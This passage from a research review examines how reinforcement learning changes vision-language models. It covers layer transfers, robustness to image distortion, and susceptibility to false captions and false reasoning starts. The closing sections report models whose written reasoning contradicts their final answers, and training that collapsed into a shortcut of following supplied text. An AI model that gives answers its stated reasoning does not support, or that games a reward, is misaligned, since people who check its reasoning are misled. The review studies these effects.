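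Applying the constant to the second half of the layers raised accuracy from 28.9% to 33.9% in FrozenLake, from 25.0% to 27.9% in Sokoban, from 82.2% to 83.3% in reading blurred playing cards, and from 78.8% to 80.5% in naming objects in a simulated home. Directing attention to text instead lowered the FrozenLake score to 23.3%. More attention to the image can therefore help this model, although the gains amount to nine more correct images in FrozenLake and two more in the card task.

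It is less clear that reinforcement learning works mainly by directing attention to the image. By a rough calculation from the average shares, a constant of about 0.07 would reproduce the shift that training produced. The smallest nonzero constant the researchers tried was 0.25, which would raise the image's share to about 29%, so the intervention tests a much larger shift than the one they observed. Adding the constant also helped after reinforcement learning, by 3.9 to 7.8 points in FrozenLake. If training had worked mainly that way, the constant should have helped less afterwards.

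### Moving layers between models

In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked more closely at the language model. They took models apart and reassembled them, in what they call a Frankenstein-style analysis. They studied three published VLMs (OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1), each trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning on a mix of visual and mathematical tasks.

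The researchers first tested which of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B mattered for vision and reasoning before further training. For vision, they took two images that differed in one respect, such as the word shown, and swapped their image vectors at a single layer. If the answer changed, the model was still using the image at that layer. Recognising objects depended mostly on the early third of the layers, while reading, counting and locating depended mostly on the early and middle thirds. For reasoning, they skipped one layer at a time while the model worked on text-only mathematics. The late third mattered most.

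SFT and reinforcement learning both changed the middle layers most. In the middle and late layers, the changes from reinforcement learning were concentrated in fewer directions than those from SFT. In all three models, reasoning tokens also attended more to the image in these layers after reinforcement learning, a shift in the same direction as the one Zhang and colleagues measured.

Li and colleagues then copied layers from each reinforcement-learning model into its SFT predecessor and measured three abilities. Vision is the share of general questions that the model answers correctly with the image but not with a black rectangle in its place. Vision-to-reasoning alignment is the share of mathematical questions that it answers correctly both from the image and from a written description of that image. Reasoning is accuracy on text-only mathematics. Each cell gives the change in points from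 the SFT model for OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1, in that order.

| Layers copied | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle and late | −5, −7, +2 | +4, +5, +3 | +3, +1, +4 |
| Early and middle | −2, +1, +1 | +8, +4, +2 | 0, +4, +3 |
| Middle | −3, −3, 0 | +3, +6, +4 | +2, −4, +5 |
| Late | +1, −3, +2 | +3, +4, +2 | −5, +4, +3 |

The researchers conclude that the consistent benefit of reinforcement learning lies in the middle and late layers. Of the four options tested, only copying these layers improved both alignment and reasoning in every model. But copying the early and middle layers did almost as well, and alignment rose in every row. All the scores are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions per test and a sampling error of up to five points. The results are good evidence that copying layers can transfer useful changes, but they only weakly indicate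 which layers hold those changes.

The falls in the vision score are also ambiguous. A question stops counting towards that score if the model learns to guess the answer when shown the black rectangle instead of the real image, even if it reads the real image as well as before.

Li and colleagues also froze one third of the language model during reinforcement learning. Without freezing, alignment rose from 21 to 29 and reasoning from 26 to 34. With the late layers frozen, alignment reached 27 and reasoning 34. Li and colleagues describe the late layers as necessary for the gains, but most of the improvement occurred even with those layers frozen. Freezing the early layers gave 31 and 36, slightly better than training everything, so the early layers don't seem to need training.

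This study provides little information about the vision encoder. According to its main text, the merges carry over any integrated encoder weights, but according to its appendix, they copy only the language model's layers.

### Reconciling the results

Song and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with SFT, while Zhang and colleagues compare a model with its own earlier checkpoints. Both sets of results can be right if SFT slightly damages an encoder and reinforcement learning leaves it roughly unchanged. An encoder can also get better at outlining objects in photographs without making the holes in a simple grid easier to count.

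The training signals also differ in how closely they target visual detail. A pair of answers that disagree about the pattern on a curtain singles out one detail, whereas a reward for reaching the goal in FrozenLake covers a whole sequence of moves. An IoU reward falls between the two. It measures a visual result directly, but it reaches the encoder only through the box coordinates that the model outputs as digits. V-Triune is the only project here that clearly used an IoU reward and also compared trained and frozen encoders, and its gains came from the language model.

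On present evidence, changes to the language model alone can produce large gains in measured perception. Reinforcement learning can also produce a better encoder than SFT does, but it is not yet known whether that encoder is better than the one it started with.

Settling this would require training the same model twice with an IoU reward, once with the encoder frozen and once with it trainable at a learning rate low enough to avoid collapse. Researchers would need to test the encoder on its own before and after training, and compare the results with an SFT run on the same images. They could also swap the encoders of the trained and untrained models. If the trained language model kept its gains with the old encoder, the gains would not depend on changes to the encoder. If the gains disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because two parts trained together can come to depend on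 each other without either improving at perception.

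## Whether the trained models are more robust

Developers want the gains from training to hold when the tasks, images or prompts change. Papers often call this robustness, but they use the word for several different claims, some much better supported than others.

### What robustness can mean

A trained model may do better on unfamiliar tasks. It may answer more questions correctly when images are blurred or distorted, or its accuracy may drop less on such images than it did before training. It may also answer according to the image when a caption or prompt contradicts it.

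A trained model can answer more questions correctly on damaged images and still lose more accuracy to the damage. Suppose an untrained model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, but misses 6 of those when the images are blurred. After training, it also answers 10 harder questions, for a total of 80. With blurred images, the trained model misses the same 6 questions and 4 of the new ones. It now answers 70 questions on blurred images instead of 64, but its loss has grown from 6 to 10, even though blurring has the same effect on the original 70 questions as before.

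### Locating objects from unfamiliar descriptions

The best-known evidence for better performance on unfamiliar tasks comes from VLM-R1, where the main reward was the IoU of a single box. VLM-R1 trained a 3B model on RefCOCO and two related datasets, which describe objects by position or appearance, and tested it on LISA-Grounding, where finding the object takes some knowledge or inference. For example, the model must work out which player in a football match is the goalkeeper.

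| Test and training method | Untrained | After 100 steps | After 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-Grounding, reinforcement learning | 56.51 | 61.82 | 63.14 |
| LISA-Grounding, SFT | 56.51 | 55.91 | 54.82 |
| RefCOCO, reinforcement learning | 88.70 | 88.70 | 90.55 |
| RefCOCOg, reinforcement learning | 86.05 | 85.95 | 87.10 |

Reinforcement learning clearly transferred better than SFT, but the timing suggests that better box placement was not the main reason. Four fifths of the gain on LISA-Grounding came in the first 100 steps, when scores on the familiar datasets had hardly moved. The model may have learned to use written reasoning, which the format reward required, on descriptions that need it. RefCOCO's annotations contain no reasoning for SFT to imitate. Training with the IoU reward but without written reasoning would help distinguish between the two explanations.

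Transfer was less consistent in detection, where the reward was mAP with the penalty for surplus boxes. On OVDEval, the trained 3B model scored lower than the untrained one for objects described by position, by material (9.7 compared with 11.6) and by negation (37.7 compared with 38.7). Training improved all three scores at 32B. Training on COCO's one-word labels, which had lowered mAP, also lowered the overall OVDEval score from 25.5 to 24.5. A perception reward can therefore help with unfamiliar descriptions, but it doesn't do so reliably.

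### When the model must answer without reasoning

A trained skill can also depend on the form of the response. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately on three tasks and tested each resulting model on its own task, with and without written reasoning. The tasks were judging whether the message on a banner was positive or negative, telling apart 100 types of aircraft, and answering spatial questions from the SAT dataset. The reward checked the answer by rule, so these are answer rewards, although recognising an aircraft is mostly perception.

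| Task | Untrained, no reasoning | SFT, no reasoning | SFT, with reasoning | Reinforcement learning, no reasoning | Reinforcement learning, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banners | 80.72 | 90.74 | 90.21 | 97.22 | 97.83 |
| Aircraft | 55.48 | 75.85 | 75.84 | 63.57 | 83.32 |
| Spatial questions | 56.85 | 58.24 | 59.62 | 61.01 | 62.23 |

With reasoning, reinforcement learning beat SFT on all three tasks. When the model had to answer without reasoning, its accuracy on aircraft fell by almost 20 points, leaving it 12 points behind SFT. The SFT model recognised aircraft equally well with or without reasoning. A developer who trains with reasoning and later turns it off to save time could therefore lose most of the gain. On the other two tasks, turning reasoning off made little difference.

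Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding longer reasoning, with

$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(L-100)}},$$

where $L$ is the length of the response. They describe the sigmoid as a way to stabilise length, but in practice it works almost as a switch. A response of 95 tokens earns 0.007 and one of 105 earns 0.993. According to their training curves, this reward improved accuracy on the spatial questions and reduced it on aircraft, so more reasoning isn't a general route to better recognition.

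### Higher accuracy on distorted images, and a larger loss

The most direct evidence on damaged images comes from SSL4RL, in which Guo and colleagues trained a 3B model on image puzzles such as recognising rotations. The puzzle rewards concern perception, but none is a standard detection or caption metric. They tested the models on MMBench with two levels of distortion. The weak level applied colour changes, conversion to grey, blur and horizontal flips, each with probability one half. The strong level also replaced each image with two random crops.

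They report higher accuracy at both levels and conclude that the training made the model more robust. Comparing the scores with those on clean images gives a less favourable result:

| Training task | Clean | Weak distortion | Loss | Strong distortion | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 66.8 | 6.2 | 59.6 | 13.4 |
| Rotation | 80.4 | 72.1 | 8.3 | 63.4 | 17.0 |
| Position | 80.1 | 71.7 | 8.4 | 64.4 | 15.7 |
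| Jigsaw | 77.8 | 70.8 | 7.0 | 62.0 | 15.8 |
| Contrastive | 69.3 | 59.9 | 9.3 | 51.3 | 18.0 |

Distortion lowered the scores of all four trained models more than those of the untrained one, even as a share of their clean scores. The rotation model's lead over the untrained model shrank from 7.4 points on clean images to 5.3 under weak distortion and 3.8 under strong distortion. Users with poor images would still be better off with the rotation model.

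This doesn't prove that training made the model more fragile, because a model with more correct answers can lose more of them. In the extreme case of questions about relations, the untrained model scored only 41.5% with clean images and 45.1% with weakly distorted ones, while the rotation model fell from 80.5% to 72.9%. The untrained model's scores also fit the suspicion that it struggled with the form of these questions rather than with seeing the picture.

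Results for other question types are mixed. Under weak distortion, the rotation model lost less than the untrained model on logical reasoning (4.8 points compared with 12.2) and on details of single objects (11.9 compared with 13.6). It lost more on the general content of a scene, on attributes and on comparisons between objects. A fairer comparison would use only questions that both models answer correctly on clean images, and count how many each gets wrong when the images are distorted.

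The distortions can also change the right answer. A horizontal flip swaps left and right, and a crop that keeps as little as 8% of the picture may remove the object the question is about. Some of the drop in performance therefore comes from missing information, which training could not restore.

The contrastive model had the largest losses and the lowest scores. This is the most surprising result, because its puzzle used the same kinds of alteration as the distortion test. It suggests that practice with distorted images is not enough to make a model robust to them.

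### Damage of increasing severity

A second test by Guo and colleagues gives better evidence for a smaller loss. They ran the position model on a separate benchmark with about 16,000 questions and ten types of image damage at five levels of severity. The table shows the results for some of these types and the average of all ten.

| Damage | Mildest level, untrained | Mildest level, trained | Severest level, untrained | Severest level, trained |
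|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 68.0 | 68.1 | 28.6 | 34.0 |
| Defocus blur | 60.3 | 61.4 | 33.0 | 37.3 |
| Snow | 61.1 | 61.3 | 38.8 | 41.3 |
| Brightness | 68.5 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| Pixelation | 60.3 | 60.8 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Average of all ten types | 62.5 | 63.1 | 38.7 | 41.2 |

The trained model scored only slightly higher than the untrained model at the mildest level of damage, so it had few extra points to lose. Its average score fell by 22.0 points between the mildest and most severe levels, compared with 23.9 for the untrained model. It lost less under eight of the ten types of damage and almost the same amount under the other two.

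Training did improve robustness on this benchmark, but only modestly, removing less than a tenth of the average fall. The result also comes from one training task and a 3B model. Training a 7B model on the same kinds of puzzle helped little on clean images, raising its MMBench score from 86.4% to 87.7% at best.

The two tests' results are compatible. On MMBench, training produced a large gain on clean images, but distorting the images erased part of it. On the other benchmark, training produced almost no gain on lightly damaged images and a small gain on badly damaged ones. Guo and colleagues also took their basic set of about 4,000 training images from MMBench, without using its questions. Familiarity with clean versions of those images may have raised the clean scores, which would make the losses from distortion look larger.

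### Which kinds of damage matter most

The type of image damage can matter more than how bad it looks. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models with 49 kinds of alteration. It applied 42 at three strengths and seven at one, giving 133 altered versions of each image. It used 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro.

Severe darkening lowered MMBench scores by only 1.6 points on average across nine models, while a mild "glass blur", which mimics looking through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered them by 10.3. The worst alteration was strong upsampling, which leaves resizing artefacts and reduced scores by 26 to 34 points depending on the model. With heavy JPEG compression, the Qwen3-VL models' scores fell by only about 0.3 points.

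Saxena and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because the models divide images into patches. Darkening an image preserves the arrangement of shapes within each patch, whereas warping or resampling disturbs it. If they are right, an average score across many kinds of colour change and noise could greatly overstate how safe a model is in a product that resizes images badly.

This pattern matters for perception rewards because these alterations disturb the spatial structure that a box depends on. Neither benchmark tests box prediction, however, so we don't know how far IoU would fall. A test of this would also have to warp, rotate or flip the reference boxes along with the images. Otherwise, it would penalise a model for correctly locating an object in its new position.

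### Models that reason at length

The same benchmark includes Qwen3-VL in two versions, an Instruct version that answers directly and a Thinking version that writes long reasoning first. The Thinking versions score much higher on MMMU-Pro, which has university-level questions with ten options. Subtracting each model's largest loss from its clean score shows how much of that lead remains in the worst case:

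| Model | Clean accuracy | Largest loss | Accuracy at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Instruct | 31.5 | 7.4 | 24.1 |
| 4B Thinking | 43.5 | 19.1 | 24.4 |
| 8B Instruct | 35.2 | 9.0 | 26.2 |
| 8B Thinking | 50.0 | 23.1 | 26.9 |

The lead of 12 to 15 points almost disappears. The Instruct models score about 24% with no image, so in the worst case all four models do little better than an Instruct model guessing from the text.

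The Thinking models do better when the results are averaged over all 133 settings. They lost 2.5 and 3.8 points on MMMU-Pro, so they kept most of their lead. On MMBench, the 4B Thinking version lost 1.8 points and the 4B Instruct version 1.9, while the 8B Thinking version lost 3.0 and the 8B Instruct version 2.5. Longer reasoning thus raised accuracy in most conditions but gave little protection against the most damaging alterations.

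These comparisons are only indirect evidence about perception rewards. The two versions differ in their training examples and reasoning length, as well as in any rewards, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of training with IoU or another perception metric.

### Missing images and deliberate attacks

Saxena and colleagues also removed the images altogether and measured how much each model benefits from seeing. If $A$ is accuracy with clean images, $A_\varnothing$ accuracy without images and $A_c$ accuracy under an alteration $c$, then

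$$\text{share of the visual benefit lost}=\frac{A-A_c}{A-A_\varnothing}.$$

Qwen3-VL-4B scored 88.4% on MMBench with images and 40.2% without, so images added 48.2 points. Strong upsampling lowered its score by 26.3 points, or 55% of that gain. On MMMU-Pro, images added an average of only 11.9 points across nine models, so a model can seem robust on a benchmark like this simply because it hardly needs the image. On average, altering the images even raised Qwen3-VL-4B's MMMU-Pro score slightly.

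A high score without an image doesn't show robustness either, because a multiple-choice test gives credit for lucky guesses. If someone forgets to attach a photograph, the useful response is to say so, and researchers would have to count how often a model does this. Reward training could make that response less common, because when every training question comes with a usable image, a reward for correct answers or boxes never reinforces saying that the image is missing.

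In a deliberate attack, someone searches for a small change to the image that alters the model's output. Random blur or noise is a poor test of resistance to such attacks, because a model can withstand almost all random changes and still fail on one an attacker has chosen. Few published tests appear to compare how a VLM performs under such attacks before and after training with a perception reward.

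*RobustVLA* (2025) reports a loosely related result from robotics. It studies models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, concludes that reinforcement learning that only maximises task success is not enough when conditions vary, and proposes training for stability as well. With random noise added to the robot's actions, this method succeeded in 54.8% of attempts on average, compared with 53.5% for the best alternative. The lead is small, and the noise disturbs movements rather than images, so the experiment provides little evidence about perception in VLMs.

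### False captions and false starts

Text can mislead a model even when the image is clear. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, examines this in five published models: SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL-Spatial. Other groups had trained all five from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, in some cases after supervised fine-tuning.

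The models were trained with different rewards. Vision-R1's reward depends on the format and the final answer, and Video-R1 adapts GRPO to the order of events in video. SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial use objectives tied to the layout of objects or positions in the image, which makes them closer to perception rewards. VLAA-Thinker combines several rewards. The comparison is therefore mainly about reinforcement learning in general rather than perception rewards.

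Before adding any false text, Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on five sets of questions about counting and spatial relations:

| Model | 3DSRBench | CV-Bench | Spatial-MM, objects | Spatial-MM, several steps | WhatsUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.3 | 78.6 | 70.0 | 61.2 | 96.9 |
| SpaceR | 56.7 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 54.4 | 96.8 |
| Video-R1 | 56.6 | 72.7 | 69.5 | 50.2 | 94.6 |
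| Vision-R1 | 54.2 | 73.8 | 68.7 | 54.4 | 95.0 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 57.6 | 77.0 | 71.4 | 58.3 | 97.4 |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | 53.3 | 82.3 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 94.4 |

Of the 25 scores for trained models, 17 are below the untrained model's, and no trained model has a higher average. Much of the shortfall comes from the set of questions that require several reasoning steps. That set has only about 310 questions, so each score on it has a sampling error of almost three points. Without it, SpaceR and VLAA-Thinker average slightly higher than the untrained model. Even so, these results are a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning on one kind of visual question will help with another.

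Making the models skip their reasoning raised 12 of the 25 scores, lowered 12 and left one unchanged. ViGoRL-Spatial scored higher without reasoning on all five sets. The heavy dependence on reasoning that Chen and colleagues found for aircraft therefore does not hold in general.

The researchers then added false text in two ways. A false caption comes before the question and supports a wrong option. If the question is how many chairs there are, the caption might give the number as five when there are two. A false start puts the same claim at the beginning of the model's reasoning, and the model has to continue from there.

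Both kinds of text lowered accuracy substantially, but the effect varied by model. A false start drove the probability of the correct option close to zero in VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, while it stayed fairly high in SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial. Those two have the most spatial training objectives, so a perception-related reward may help a model keep its answer consistent with the image. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison covers five models that also differ in their data and earlier training.

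Several control experiments show that the content of the text matters, not just its presence. An empty caption ("This is an image.") changed accuracy very little, and a correct caption raised it. Expressing doubt about a false caption, for example by saying it might be wrong, recovered much of the lost accuracy. But expressing the same doubt about a correct caption lowered accuracy, even though the image supported the caption. The models seem to respond more to how confident the text sounds than to whether it matches the image.

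Giving the models an extra option, "I'm not sure", didn't solve the problem. When the captions were false, the models chose it for between 0.3% and 9.9% of questions on average, and accuracy usually fell slightly. In most of their errors, therefore, the models chose a wrong answer even though they could have expressed doubt.

The probability SpaceR originally gave to the correct option was a good predictor of which answers would withstand a false start. When a question it still answered correctly was compared with one it didn't, the correctly answered question had the higher original probability about 95% of the time. For Vision-R1 the figure was 64%, and under false captions it was between 64% and 73% for all five models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence could help filter out errors, but this measure requires knowing the correct answer. A developer can measure the spread of probability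 over the options without knowing the answer, but it was a weaker predictor in almost every case.

### Correct answers with contradictory reasoning

Some models given a false claim at the start accepted it in their reasoning but still gave the correct final answer. A model's reasoning and answer can also disagree without any false text. In one example, a model reasoned that a room had one curtain, then chose the correct option, two.

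To measure what they call faithfulness, Zhao and colleagues asked a judge model whether each final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning before it. This tests only whether the two agree, not whether the reasoning caused the answer. The judgement is fairly easy, and three judge models all agreed on 89% to 94% of responses.

The models least affected by false text also had the most mismatches between their reasoning and their answers, even on unaltered questions, which complicates any ranking by accuracy. A model whose answers don't depend on its own false reasoning is better for someone who only needs the answer, but a person who reads the reasoning to check the answer may reject a correct answer or trust an explanation that had little to do with it.

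Four closed models, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy and contradicted themselves less often. They often noticed that the caption did not match the image. They still made errors, and one described a cooler as a "bucket" to fit the caption. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most robust to the false text.

Zhao and colleagues take the gap as evidence of a shortcoming in current open-source reinforcement learning. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the training method, since the closed models also differ in data and probably in size. The test was also easier for the closed models. The researchers could not insert text into these models' reasoning, so they asked the models to begin with the false claim. The researchers also excluded responses without an answer, such as refusals.

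### What happens during training

Comparing finished models can't show whether reinforcement learning made them easier to mislead, so Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested it during training. They used GRPO without a KL penalty on 32,000 spatial questions and 15,000 counting questions, and added 2,100 geometry problems in some runs. A well-formatted response earned 1 if the final answer was right and 0.1 if it was wrong. This is an answer reward, although a correct answer to a counting question is itself a perceptual result.

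According to the paper's abstract, reinforcement learning can erode robustness. In these runs, absolute accuracy rose over training, even with false captions and false starts, but models trained on ordinary questions still did much worse with a false caption than without one.

Agreement between reasoning and answer generally declined over the same period, even on unaltered questions. The reward did not prevent this, because a response that argues that there is one curtain but answers "two" gets the same reward as one that counts both curtains correctly. GRPO then makes every token in the inconsistent response more likely, including the mistaken argument.

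Changing the training data reduced the effect of false captions. In one set of runs, 40% of the prompts for spatial and counting questions included extra text, split equally among true captions, false captions, true starts and false starts. The true captions are necessary because a policy trained only on false ones could learn to reject every caption without using the image. After this training, accuracy with false captions was close to accuracy on unaltered questions. False starts remained harder to resist. The researchers suspect that models have a strong tendency to continue reasoning they have already begun, but can more easily ignore a caption.

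The altered data did not stop the decline in agreement between answer and reasoning, so Zhao and colleagues tried a consistency reward, which gives credit only if the answer is right and the reasoning supports it. This reward preserved the agreement when used with ordinary data, but combining it with the altered data made training collapse into shortcuts, in which the policy followed true captions and true starts instead of learning to tell true text from false.

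An example suggests how this could happen. Suppose an image shows two chairs, and the model's reasoning begins with the claim that there are five. Leaving aside credit for format, the two rewards are as follows:

| Reasoning | Final answer | Answer reward | Consistency reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts five chairs | Five | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts five chairs | Two | 1 | 0 |
| Corrects the claim to two | Two | 1 | 1 |

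Some models had handled false starts by giving a right answer that contradicted their reasoning. The consistency reward removes the credit for such answers, so only a response that explicitly corrects the false start earns any. If none of the sampled responses does this, they all score the same and the group gives GRPO no learning signal. When the added text is true, the policy can earn full credit by repeating it. Following the text is therefore much easier to learn than checking it.

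The size of these effects is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues found that results varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between training datasets. The collapse fits a pattern seen with detection rewards, where reinforcement learning mostly selected among behaviours the model could already produce. A model that rarely corrects false claims in its own reasoning may first need to learn how from examples, which Zhao and colleagues propose taking from people or stronger models.
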